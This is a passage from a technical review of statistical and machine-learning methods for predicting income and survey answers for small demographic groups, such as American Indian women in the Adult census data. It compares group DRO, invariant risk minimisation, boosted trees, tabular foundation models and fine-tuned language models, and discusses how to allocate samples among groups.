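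If the true coefficients are $400 and $300, the estimator gives $300. If they were $400 and −$100, it would give zero, because any other value would make predictions for one of the groups worse than leaving the feature out. In general, the estimator takes the weighted average of the groups' coefficient lists that is closest to zero. It keeps effects that all groups share and drops those that differ in direction between groups.

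For a new group, this caution helps only under the weighted-average condition that often failed in Li and Zhang's simulations. For an existing small group, the estimator can also discard the group's own pattern and use the smaller effects found in other groups, even when that pattern is well known.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for relations that hold in every group. The usual version minimises

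Σ_g [L_g(model) + λ·(slope_g)²]

where slope_g is the rate at which the group's error changes when all the model's predictions are multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. If the slope is zero, rescaling the predictions would not help that group. With a large λ, the model must have a slope near zero in every group at once.

In the example with one age coefficient, only a coefficient of zero satisfies this condition, because the best value is $300 for American Indian women and $400 for everyone else. Strict invariance would therefore remove age from the model. If the standard deviation is 13 years for age and $20,000 for the noise, dropping age would add 3.8% of the noise variance to the error for American Indian women and 6.8% for everyone else. Using everyone else's coefficient for American Indian women would add only 0.4% to their error, because the two coefficients are similar.

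IRM is better suited to relations that reverse between groups, as when a feature happens to go with the outcome in the training data but not in a new place. It assumes that whatever held in all the observed groups will hold in the next one. It must also estimate a slope for each group from that group's records, and 119 people are too few to reliably tell a slope of $300 from one of $400.

### Tree ensembles against robust training

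Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, ran what was then the largest comparison of these methods on tabular data. They fitted 17 kinds of model to eight datasets, with more than 340,000 combinations of settings. The models included boosted trees, logistic regression, ordinary neural networks, seven robust training methods for neural networks (including group DRO), and three fairness methods built on trees. In each dataset they defined four groups from two yes-or-no traits. For the census data, the traits were sex and whether the person was White.

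The table shows each method's best result under any settings, in percentages. LightGBM and XGBoost are two implementations of boosted trees, and the fairness constraint limits how much predictions or error rates may differ between groups. The ACSIncome cutoff here is $56,000.

| Method | Adult: overall | Adult: worst group | ACSIncome: overall | ACSIncome: worst group | ACSPublicCoverage: overall | ACSPublicCoverage: worst group |
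|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 87.4 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| XGBoost | 87.5 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 74.4 |
| Boosted trees with a fairness constraint | 87.0 | 84.5 | 82.3 | 79.6 | 78.9 | 74.2 |
| Ordinary neural network | 85.7 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 73.8 |
| Group DRO | 85.0 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| Logistic regression | 85.2 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 71.8 |

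Group DRO had lower worst-group accuracy than an ordinary neural network on all three tasks, even though it optimises worst-group performance. Group DRO did about as well as logistic regression. LightGBM had the best or tied-for-best worst-group accuracy on six of the eight datasets. XGBoost's lead over group DRO was statistically significant on both ACS tasks.

Picking each method's best result favours methods with more settings to try, and LightGBM had 12,544 combinations compared with 1,620 for group DRO. This doesn't explain the result, because LightGBM beat the best group DRO model on each task even with its default settings, with worst-group accuracy of 83.4% on Adult, 79.3% on ACSIncome and 73.8% on ACSPublicCoverage. The trees also took much less computing time. All the XGBoost models for ACSIncome took one day on ordinary processors, while a sweep of another robust method took 58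 days on a graphics processor.

Robust training has a further weakness when researchers choose among many models. Some choose the model with the lowest average error among the worst-predicted share of people, a measure that several robust methods minimise directly. Gardner and colleagues found that robust models chosen this way could have much lower worst-group accuracy than the best robust models, whereas tree-based models chosen this way stayed close to their best.

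The robust objectives require a model whose output changes smoothly with its coefficients, so they could not be used to train the trees. The difference in accuracy may therefore come from the type of model, trees or neural networks, rather than from the objectives. For this reason, the comparison doesn't show that the robust objectives are useless. Gardner and colleagues think the trees' worst-group accuracy probably follows from their overall accuracy.

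The choice of groups also limits what we can learn from this comparison about small groups. On Adult, the worst-predicted group was almost certainly White men, the largest group, because models predict men's incomes less accurately than women's and high incomes are more common among White men than among other men. Group DRO would therefore have given extra weight to a group that already supplied 59% of the records. American Indian women were 119 of the 2,129 women who were not White, so a 10-point fall in their accuracy would lower the accuracy for non-White women as a whole by only about half a point.

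### Group DRO on race-and-income groups

Konti and colleagues tested group DRO on their six race-and-income groups in Adult. They had rebalanced education levels only in the training data, so the groups' features changed between training and testing. The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs. The last column is the worst-group accuracy plus the range between the worst and best groups.

| Training | Average of six groups | Worst group | Best group |
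|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7 | 8.2 | 99.7 |
| Robust, without groups | 51.7 | 2.9 | 100.0 |
| Group DRO | 69.5 | 56.1 | 81.8 |
| Konti and colleagues' method | 71.5 | 61.3 | 80.6 |

Their method extends group DRO to allow for errors in what the data show about each group. For each training record, it searches for a slightly altered version on which the model does worse, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then computes the group errors on the altered records and updates the weights and coefficients as group DRO does. This suits small groups, whose few records may not be typical. But the penalty was the same for every group, so the method allowed no more uncertainty for a group of 501 people than for one of 30,301.

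The improvement of about five points over group DRO is roughly 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The researchers reported the result for the best of several penalties, but worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% with all of them. The advantage was larger when they varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%, with their method's worst-group accuracy at 60% to 63%, compared with about 40% to 45% for group DRO.

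The rise from 8% to 56% is harder to interpret because the ordinary network was weak. Konti and colleagues list only 200 training rounds in their settings, and if the ordinary network had no more than that, it may have been undertrained. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* reports 2026 tests that also paired traits with income on Adult but had no education shift. In those tests, worst-group accuracy was 45% for an ordinary network, 53% for XGBoost and 74% for group DRO. Group DRO's gain over XGBoost was about 21 points, much less than the 48 points between Konti and colleagues' first and third rows.

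These figures aren't comparable with Gardner and colleagues' 80.7% for group DRO on Adult. Konti and colleagues group people by race and income, while Gardner and colleagues group them by race and sex. A rule that always predicts the lower income bracket would score 0% for the worst race-and-income group, but nearly 70% for the worst race-and-sex group. Konti and colleagues also average six groups equally, while Gardner and colleagues' overall accuracy counts each person once. Only Konti and colleagues changed the education levels between training and testing.

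Which method does better can depend on how the groups are defined. XGBoost beat group DRO on groups defined by race and sex, but lost to it by 21 points on groups defined partly by income. Both results would follow if group DRO predicted "above" more often, as in the earlier example with a lower cutoff.

### Transfer between states

Domain generalisation is a harder test, because the training data includes no records from the target domain. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports that researchers had studied it mainly on images and text, and had apparently never applied several standard methods to tables. In the existing evidence, many robust and domain generalisation methods did not beat ordinary training.

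The 2026 tests on traits paired with income included transfers between three states on ACSIncome, in which the researchers trained on one state's records and tested on another's. For sex and for race (in two categories), they took the figure for the worst of the four groups formed by pairing the trait with income, then averaged the two figures. The table shows the results in percentages.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary neural network | XGBoost | Group DRO |
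|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Arizona | 59.4 | 59.0 | 78.4 |
| Michigan | Arizona | 56.3 | 59.0 | 75.5 |
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | 73.8 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| Arizona | Massachusetts | 60.2 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| Michigan | Michigan | 58.0 | 62.8 | 76.7 |
| Massachusetts | Michigan | 71.3 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy in every row and lost at most three points when applied to a new state. Ordinary training was much less stable. An XGBoost model trained in Massachusetts was nine points better for the worst group in Michigan than one trained in Michigan. Massachusetts has more high earners, so a model trained there probably predicts "above" more often, which helps the group that models usually get wrong. Ordinary models' worst-group accuracy seems to depend largely on where training puts the cutoff.

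That suggests a simple alternative to group DRO, an ordinary model with a cutoff chosen to balance the groups, but the 30 baselines did not include one. Group DRO had other advantages. Its training used everyone's group label, and the researchers chose its final version by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, while they chose the ordinary network's by overall accuracy.

Methods trained without group labels did much worse. In figures from an earlier study by Tong and colleagues, seven of the eight such methods compared had lower average worst-group accuracy in the transfers between states than the ordinary network's 62.6%, and only the eighth beat XGBoost's 64.3%. One of the seven, EIIL, is related to IRM. It divides the training records into artificial groups across which relations differ as much as possible, then trains a model to be robust across them. Its worst-group accuracy averaged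 59.9% in the transfers and was 39.0% on Adult, where the ordinary network reached 45.3%.

Weighting also has limits for simpler questions. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) estimates the share of people with high incomes in one state from another state's records. Estimators that also model the outcome gave more reliable confidence intervals than weighting alone, but the intervals still missed the true share too often for California, New York and Tennessee.

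Most tests on other kinds of data also give little reason to use specialised methods. In one standard image test, models train on three styles of picture and predict for a fourth. The accuracies collected in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) are 85.5% for ordinary training, 84.4% for group DRO and 83.5% for IRM. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on video, sound, text and sensor data, with the same data splits and amount of tuning for every method. They concluded that specialised methods offered only marginal improvements over ordinary training.

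That conclusion is a little stronger than the figures support. For detecting faults in motors, the best specialised method reached 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ordinary training. But the ranking changed from task to task, and the method that did best on one set of cooking videos came last on the motors. For judging sentiment, the best method gained less than a percentage point over ordinary training. There would be no reliable way to choose the best method for a new prediction problem in advance.

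### Does the worst group gain at others' expense?

The usual objection to training for the worst-predicted group is that it makes predictions less accurate for other people. This is true on the training data, because ordinary training finds the lowest average error the model can reach. Any other model of the same kind that does better for one group must therefore do worse, on average, for everyone else.

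When the error for a very small group falls, the unavoidable increase in the average error for everyone else is tiny. If the average error for American Indian women in Adult fell by 0.10, the average for the other 32,442 people would have to rise by at least 0.10 × 119/32,442, or 0.0004. If the error for all 10,771 women fell by the same amount, the error for men would have to rise by at least 0.05. The actual increase can be larger, because group DRO counts only the highest group error. Unlike the penalty on differences that Dwork and colleagues analysed, group DRO doesn't reward worse predictions for a better-predicted group, but it doesn't prevent them either.

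In Konti and colleagues' experiment, predictions for the best-predicted group were right almost 100% of the time under ordinary training, but no group averaged more than 82% under group DRO. The best-predicted group must have been one of the low-earning groups, and low earners are 76% of the people in the data. The trade-off was modest in the Massachusetts figures, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points compared with XGBoost and lowered the average of the four groups by 0.9. Neither study reports accuracy over all people, so the effect on overall accuracy is unknown. Gardner and colleagues do report overall accuracy. On the three census tasks, group DRO was 0.5 to 1.2 points less accurate overall than the ordinary network, and it did not improve accuracy for the worst group.

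A trade-off on the training data does not always carry over to new people. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists average accuracy on four image and text datasets. Group DRO lowered it from 95.0% to 92.9% on photographs of celebrities, but raised it from 84.1% to 93.5% on photographs of birds and by smaller amounts on the two text datasets. The bird photographs are more misleading than census features usually are, because most of the training pictures show water birds on water and land birds on land, and an ordinary model that relies on the background fails on the exceptions.

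Having too few records can also limit how much a small group gains when a model gives up accuracy for the majority. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied group DRO to an artificial dataset on which ordinary training misclassified nearly everyone in the minority groups. With group DRO, the model classified about half of them correctly but was less accurate for the majority. The study suggests that a small minority sample may not represent its group well enough for the method to do better.

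Defenders of these methods reply that some errors do more harm than others. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) acknowledges the dispute over helping rare classes at the expense of common ones, and notes that the rare cases often matter most in detecting diseases and other rare events. The argument also applies to a health agency that writes to people who may qualify for public insurance, since an unnecessary letter does little harm. It is weaker for a lender, because overestimating an applicant's income also does harm.

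The conflict between accuracy for different groups is greatest when everyone must share a single model. A separate or partially pooled model can change the coefficients for American Indian women and leave those for White men almost unchanged, so predictions for the women can improve without becoming less accurate for anyone else. Where the law forbids different coefficients for different groups, a lender can adjust only the shared model and has to decide how much accuracy to give up for one group to improve it for another.

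## Do models pretrained on other data help small groups?

The methods described so far learn about a small group from its own records or from other people in the same data. A pretrained model also learns from a very large collection of other data. Researchers fit it once, and a user can then apply it to a new problem with few or no records. Pretraining is thus another way to supply the prior knowledge that a method needs to beat a separate model.

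Two kinds of pretrained model suit census-style data. Tabular foundation models learn from tables and predict a missing column, such as income. Language models learn from text, and researchers use them to predict how members of a group would answer a survey question.

### How a tabular foundation model predicts

*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) compares three pretrained models. TabPFN and TabICL learned from artificial tables generated from networks of causes and effects, while TabDPT learned from real tables. During pretraining, a model receives a table with some outcomes hidden and adjusts its coefficients to predict them. A model pretrained on many artificial tables learns a general procedure for making predictions from a table, but no facts about any population.

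To predict a person's income, the user supplies records with known incomes, called the context, along with the new person's features, called the query. The network's coefficients stay fixed. For a yes-or-no outcome, the last step of TabPFN gives each context record i a share of attention

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ·u) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·u)

where kᵢ and u are lists of numbers that the network computes from the record and from the query. The product kᵢ·u is larger when the two are alike in ways that mattered in pretraining. The predicted probability of an outcome is the total attention on records with that outcome. If high earners in the context get 30% of the attention, the new person's probability of a high income is 30%.

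Group size matters because the shares add up to 1. Suppose the context is all of Adult's training data and the query is an American Indian woman. If every record got equal attention, the 119 American Indian women would get 0.4% of it. For them to get half, each would need about 273 times as much attention as the average record from outside the group. Attention to other groups is a form of borrowing, with the same risk of bias as partial pooling. Borrowing also happens before the final shares, because earlier steps in the network use the context to compute the lists.

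These models may suit small groups. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) notes that TabPFN has outperformed carefully tuned tree ensembles on tables of fewer than 10,000 records, but that few researchers have examined its fairness in detail.

### Where a minority's attention goes

Kim, Jo and Chae simulated the problem in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026). They generated 2,000 training records, each with a yes-or-no trait and a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome matched the trait for 90% of people, and the rest formed two minority groups of about 100 each. One feature revealed the trait almost perfectly, and another gave weaker evidence about the outcome. In the test data, all four groups were the same size.

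For the median majority case, TabPFN put 97% of its attention on records from the case's own group, compared with 23% for the median minority case. Most of the other 77% probably went to people with the same trait and the opposite outcome. Accuracy was about 31% in the worst group and averaged about 66% over the four groups.

TabPFN practically matched the best possible model of the training population. Calculated from the simulation's settings, that model would be correct for roughly a third of the minority and 97% of the majority, an average of 66%. More records in the same proportions would not have helped, because the trait was a good guide to the outcome in training but useless in the test. The best rule for the test data ignores the trait and is correct for 80% of every group.

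The minorities in this simulation are defined by both a trait and an outcome, so they correspond to groups such as high earners who are not White rather than to groups such as American Indian women.

### Adapting the model without group labels

Kim and colleagues' remedy, DR-TFM, applies group DRO to a pretrained model, and does not need to know anyone's group:

1. Sort the training records into estimated groups. The method takes the network's internal description of each record and looks for clusters, separately among people with each outcome. It settled on two clusters per outcome, or four groups.
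2. Use 70% of the records as the context and the other 30% to measure errors.
3. Run group DRO on the estimated groups, but change only the small part of the network that rescales u. It multiplies each of the 64 numbers in u by a factor between 0 and 2, which changes which context records count as similar.

For TabPFN, this adjusts 8,320 of about 53 million coefficients. In the simulation, it raised the median share of attention on a case's own group from 23% to 56% for minority cases and lowered it from 97% to 64% for majority cases.

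Kim and colleagues then ran the method on the tests where group DRO had beaten XGBoost. These tests pair income with race and sex on ACSIncome, and with race, sex and marital status on Adult. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percentages, averaged over three training runs. "New state" means the training records came from a different state.

| Method | Uses true group labels | Adult | ACSIncome, same state | ACSIncome, new state |
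|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 52.6 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| TabPFN | No | 49.2 | 66.8 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN, ordinary fine-tuning | No | 50.8 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| DR-TFM, estimated groups | No | 67.9 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| DR-TFM, true groups | Yes | 72.3 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Fair-TabICL, balanced context | Yes | 72.3 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| Group DRO, neural network | Yes | 73.9 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

Pretraining alone did not raise worst-group accuracy. TabPFN was three points below XGBoost on Adult and within a point of it on ACSIncome. Three other pretrained models from 2026, EXAONE, TabFM and Causilo, reached about 53% on Adult, the same as XGBoost. The robust objective raised worst-group accuracy by 20 to 25 points, averaged over Adult and four datasets from outside the census, whichever part of the network the researchers adjusted. Adjusting only the rescaling worked best, reaching 72.6% compared with 69.0%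 for adjusting the whole network, and took a tenth of the time.

As with group DRO, some of the gain may come from predicting "above" more often. The average accuracy over the four groups, which gives high earners half the weight, rose from 75.3% to 79.6% on Adult and fell from 79.6% to 79.2% within states on ACSIncome. The study does not report overall accuracy, which could have fallen. The closest thing to a check on this explanation is a version of TabPFN that the researchers fine-tuned with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which reached only 51.0% on Adult. This is a weak test, because ordinary fine-tuning barely changed TabPFN's results.

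The method raised TabPFN's worst-group accuracy from 59.9% to 70.4% in Arizona and from 63.5% to 71.9% in Michigan, but lowered it from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts. Accuracy there also fell, to 72.8%, with a second version of DR-TFM, which trains against mixtures of predictions from ten subsets of the context instead of estimated groups. Separate runs typically differed by one to two and a half points, so these drops of six and four points are unlikely to be due to chance. A model adapted in Massachusetts and applied to Michigan also did worse than unadapted TabPFN, at 66.4% compared with 71.9%.

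With true group labels, the same procedure reached 79.3% in Massachusetts and 76.4% in the transfer to Michigan. Kim and colleagues suggest that the estimated groups in the transfer did not match the groups used to evaluate the model, and the same is probably true within Massachusetts. The clusters follow whatever patterns stand out most in the network's description of the records, which may be patterns of occupation or age instead of race or sex. The ordinary model also already performed better for the worst group in Massachusetts than in the other states, so adaptation had less room to help there and adapting to the wrong groups could do more harm.

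### Which records should the context contain?

A simpler approach is to change the records in the context without changing the network. Kenfack and colleagues tried three ways. One transforms the features to reduce their correlation with a demographic trait. Another includes equal numbers of people from each group in the context. The last trains a separate classifier to predict each person's trait from their other features, and keeps only the people whose trait it can't predict confidently. The context then contains little information about the trait, so the model is less able to rely on it.

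They tested these on eight datasets, including all five of Ding and colleagues' ACS tasks. Keeping the uncertain records consistently improved measures of group fairness, with little loss of accuracy. These measures included demographic parity, the difference between groups in the share of people for whom the model predicts "yes".

Kim and colleagues reran two of the three methods with TabICL, under the name Fair-TabICL, and found the opposite ranking. On Adult, TabICL's worst-group accuracy was 51.2% with its ordinary context, 72.3% with a balanced context and 21.4% with the uncertain records. On ACSIncome within states, the figures were 66.8%, 76.1% and 66.0%, in the same order.

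The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. Adult records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a classifier can guess the sex of most married people. A context of people whose sex is hard to guess would therefore be mostly unmarried, and few unmarried people in Adult have high incomes. The model would then predict an income below the threshold for nearly everyone, which brings men's and women's predictions closer together but misses most of the high earners. A lender that judged the method by demographic parity alone would not notice these errors. The ACS relationship codes don't separate husbands from wives, which would explain why the method did so little harm there.

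Without any fitting, the balanced context matched the adapted TabPFN with true labels on Adult and came within about a point of it on ACSIncome. It even improved the worst group in Massachusetts, from 76.5% to 78.7%. The size of the gains suggests that the balancing covered income as well as race and sex, since balancing only men and women would leave high earners as rare as before.

### Are group labels worth collecting?

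True group labels raised worst-group accuracy by four to six points on Adult, five to seven on ACSIncome within states, and about eight in transfers between states. This is a strong case for recording race and sex where the law allows it. The gain was smaller on average over Adult and the four non-census datasets, where DR-TFM reached 73.7% with true labels and 72.6% with estimated groups. Even with estimated groups, it scored slightly higher than group DRO with true labels (71.8%).

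Census surveys already ask for race and sex, so the question mainly concerns lenders and agencies whose files lack them. Balancing the context requires knowing race and sex only for the records in it, not for the person whose income the model predicts. A lender could therefore ask a sample of past customers instead of every applicant.

The labels must also be fine enough to identify the small group. Kim and colleagues used two categories of race, so a balanced context may contain very few American Indian women. Balancing on finer categories leaves fewer records, because current tabular foundation models can't give some records more weight than others, as Kenfack and colleagues point out, and so records from the larger groups must be discarded. Adult has only 109 women of "Other" race, so a context with equal numbers from each of its 10 combinations of race and gender could have at most 1,090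 records, or 3% of the file. Balancing high and low earners as well would reduce the limit to about 240 records, because only about 12 of those women would be high earners if they earn above $50,000 as often as women in general.

Another approach builds fairness into pretraining. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, tested pretrained models on 120 problems, combining the five ACS tasks with three traits (gender, age and race) and eight states. The two most accurate models, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, were also among the least fair. Their own model, FairTFM, was pretrained on artificial tables in which a randomly chosen column represented a demographic trait. Training penalized the network for keeping information that would reveal that column. FairTFM improved fairness measures by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest ordinary pretrained model,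 but reduced accuracy by 2% to 11%.

FairTFM removes information about groups, whereas partial pooling and transfer learning use it. Hiding race may equalise predictions without making them more accurate for anyone. Pfohl and colleagues found race and ethnicity useful on ACSPublicCoverage, so suppressing them there would probably make a model less accurate for both small and large groups.

### Language models as stand-ins for survey respondents

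A language model can make predictions about a group without any records from it, because it was trained on text from the internet and books that describes many kinds of people. The user describes a group, adds a survey question and reads the probability that the model gives each answer. This predicts the spread of opinions in a group rather than one person's income, but it raises the same problem of borrowing information from other groups.

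*Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning* (Simmons and Savinov, 2024) is an early test of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The study divided 4,397 respondents to the American National Election Studies into 220 cells by age, race, gender, income, education and party. The model predicted each cell's average rating, from 0 to 100, of each of 11 groups, such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party. Before each prediction, it received up to six worked examples from other cells.

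The examples reduced the average error, but mainly for non-Hispanic White people, and the error for other racial groups barely changed. Simmons and Savinov suspect that their random choice of examples caused this. About three quarters of the respondents were non-Hispanic White, and Black and Hispanic people made up about an eighth each. If the examples followed those shares, a set of six would include four or five White cells on average, and 45% of sets would include no Black cell. A balanced context corrects the same imbalance in a table. The results are also noisy, because a cell had only 20 people on average.

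Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned language models on survey answers instead of giving them a few examples. Their dataset, SubPOP, pairs 3,229 questions from Pew surveys with the answers of 22 groups. The members of each group share one trait, such as living in the South, being Black or being Hindu. Training moves the model's probability for each answer towards the share of the group that chose it, and heavily penalises giving a popular answer a low probability. Every group supplied the same number of training examples, however few people it had.

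The test used about 500 questions from other Pew surveys. Suh and colleagues measured error as the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the answer scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Their human baseline is the distance between a group's answers and a random resample of those answers, which reflects only sampling error. The "gap closed" is the share of the difference in error between prompting and this baseline that fine-tuning removed. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, the smallest of the four models tested.

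| Group | In the training data | Human baseline | Prompting only | After fine-tuning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Yes | 0.012 | 0.176 | 0.097 | 48% |
| Hindu | Yes | 0.079 | 0.211 | 0.160 | 39% |
| Muslim | Yes | 0.089 | 0.202 | 0.159 | 38% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | No | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 55% |
| Very conservative | No | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.107 | 56% |
| Orthodox | No | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 30% |
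| "Other" race | No | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 28% |

Without fine-tuning, the model given a description of the group did only slightly better than giving every answer the same probability, with an average distance of 0.173 compared with 0.178. Fine-tuning reduced the average distance to 0.106 and closed 46.7% of the gap on average for the 22 groups.

Of the 22 groups, Hindu and Muslim respondents gained the least, and each made up less than 1% of a typical survey. The human baselines show that some of their higher error is sampling error in the survey answers used to judge the model. It is hard to tell how much, because sampling error can't simply be subtracted from the measured distance. The model's true error for Hindus might be close to its error for White people or well above it.

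### Groups left out of training

Fine-tuning closed 43.1% of the gap on average for groups that were not in the training data, nearly as much as for the groups that were. The training data had no age groups, yet the model improved for every age group. Some of this improvement could come from learning how Americans answer surveys in general, which would help with any group.

Suh and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model used the description of a group by comparing its predictions for that group with the real answers of another. People with similar levels of education give similar answers, and the difference grows with the distance between levels. The fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, although only two of them were in its training data, so it was using the description. The original model did not reproduce the pattern.

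The unseen groups that did well mostly resembled groups in the training data. "Very conservative" is a stronger form of "conservative", and an associate's degree lies between two levels of education in the training data. The "Other" race category has no such similar group, and Suh and colleagues think its diversity makes its answers hard to infer from those of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. American Indians, the group that most needs help from other groups' answers, have no category of their own in these data and presumably fall under "Other", where the method worked worst. Suh and colleagues did not test combinations of traits, such as American Indian women, and list them as an open question.

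More data would help somewhat. Training on a quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce one model's distance from about 0.10 to 0.07. That is still more than twice the average human baseline of 0.031. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may start with a smaller distance.

Newer work still finds that language models understate differences between groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) examined models that answer surveys in place of panel members. The models reproduced the differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Shrinkage in partial pooling draws a similar objection, but its pull weakens as a group's own records accumulate. A language model given only a description of a group has no such correction.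 *Population Fidelity* (2026) proposes recomputing a model's scores within groups, including those defined by marital status, which would at least show where the flattening is worst.

Demographic traits also help little in predicting an individual's responses. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed three datasets in which many people rated the offensiveness of each text. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text. Telling language models a rater's traits barely improved predictions of that person's rating. At the group level, however, it reduced the average squared error from 0.263 to 0.230 for models that only received instructions, and from 0.198 to 0.179 for models that the researchers trained.

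The difference follows from averaging. If σ² is the variance of personal taste that traits don't explain, the expected squared error for the average rating of n people is

(error in the model's estimate of the average) + σ²/n

With one person, the second part is so large that it hides any improvement in the first, but with a hundred people it almost disappears. The pattern held when Wang and colleagues applied the models to datasets not used in training. A pollster who needs a group's average opinion may therefore benefit from this kind of prediction, while a lender deciding on one applicant would gain very little.

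## Would more data from the small group do better than borrowing?

Borrowing makes up for a group's missing records, and the alternative is to collect more records from that group. A researcher who can afford only a fixed number of interviews has to decide how many people to interview from each group.

### Dividing a fixed number of records

Rolf and colleagues use their scaling law, in which one part of a group's error falls with its own records and another with everybody's, to find the division that gives the lowest average error in the population. Let γ_g be a group's share of the population, σ_g² the size of its own-group term, and p the power that sets how fast that term falls. The group's share of the records should be proportional to

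(γ_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

The rule comes from comparing how much one more record from each group would lower the average error. An extra record from group g lowers that group's error by an amount proportional to σ_g²/n_g^(p+1), where n_g is the number of records it already has, and the average weights this gain by γ_g. The best division makes the weighted gain the same for every group, because moving a record from one group to another then no longer helps. The total-size term doesn't affect the division, since the total is fixed.

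Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, σ² is the same for everyone, and p is 1, the usual rate for variance in a linear model. The group should then supply √0.05/(√0.05 + √0.95), or about 19%, of the records. The table shows the own-group term, as a multiple of σ²/n, for three ways of dividing n records.

| Small group's share of the records | 5% | 19% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 20.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
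| Everyone else | 1.05 | 1.23 | 2.0 |
| Population average | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

When the small group makes up 19% of the training records, its term falls by almost three quarters, everyone else's rises by a sixth, and the average falls by 28%. The average falls because an extra record lowers the term much more for a group with few records, which more than makes up for the group's small share of the population. By the same calculation, the American Indian women in Adult would have about 1,860 of the 32,561 training records instead of 119.

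The result depends heavily on the power p. With p = 0.5, the 5% group's best share is 12%, and with p = 0.1 it is 6%. In Rolf and colleagues' fits to five datasets, the powers ranged from 0.018 to 0.54 and differed between groups, although the rule assumes a single power. The fits also suggest that σ² varies. If we count men and women equally, the constants fitted to Adult give women well under half of the records, because predictions for women hardly improved as the number of women in the data grew.

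Estimating the constants from a small first sample is risky. Rolf and colleagues did this with a pilot of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then used the fitted law to choose the split that should minimise the error in the worse-predicted genre. On average, this split did better for that genre than either equal numbers or population shares, without raising the overall error. But across ten pilots, the recommended share of one genre in a new sample of 40,000 ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

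### How many records is borrowing worth?

A separate linear model with 79 features, trained on n people from the group, has a variance of about 79σ²/(n − 80). In the earlier example where all 79 coefficients differed moderately, the pooled model's bias added about 0.33σ² to the error for American Indian women. A separate model would need more than about 320 women to beat it, nearly three times as many as Adult has. If only three coefficients differed, correcting the pooled model would leave an error of roughly 0.11σ², and a separate model would need about 800 women to match it.

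With 1,860 women, a separate model's variance would be about 0.04σ², lower than either figure. But the corrected model's variance would also fall, to less than 0.01σ², because the new records would make the correction more precise. A researcher who can afford more interviews still has a reason to borrow, at least while the groups' coefficients are similar.

### More records or more questions?

Chen and colleagues studied the choice between adding people and adding variables using the Adult dataset. They used a random forest to predict whether income exceeded $50,000 from 105 features, excluding gender. In preliminary tests, they found that separate models for men and women made predictions worse for both. The table shows the errors and the gaps they estimated would remain with unlimited records of the same kind.

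| Error | Men | Women | Gap | Gap with unlimited records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners predicted "below" | 38.8% | 44.8% | 6.0 points | 4 points |
| Low earners predicted "above" | 11.1% | 3.3% | 7.8 points | 8 points |

When the training data grew from 1,000 records to 10,000, the gap among high earners shrank by 40%. Chen and colleagues concluded that giving up accuracy to equalise errors may be a mistake when the sample is small, since more data alone may narrow the gap. More data would not close the gap among low earners. Using nearest neighbours, they estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which suggests that much of the overall difference in error comes from men's incomes being harder to predict.

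Chen and colleagues looked for groups where the gap was unusually wide, to find out which variables might help. Among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. The recorded features may account for more of the variation in pay among male managers than among female managers. If so, splitting "managerial" into finer job categories could narrow the gap more than interviewing more managers. They had no finer categories to test this, and they advise estimating how much a new variable helps on a small sample before collecting it widely.

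Women are a large group in Adult, so the study doesn't directly show what more records would do for American Indian women. It is still encouraging, because Adult probably includes only about 13 high-earning American Indian women, fewer than the 36 or so high-earning women in a sample of 1,000, and extra records usually help most when there are few to begin with.

### Oversampling and pooling years

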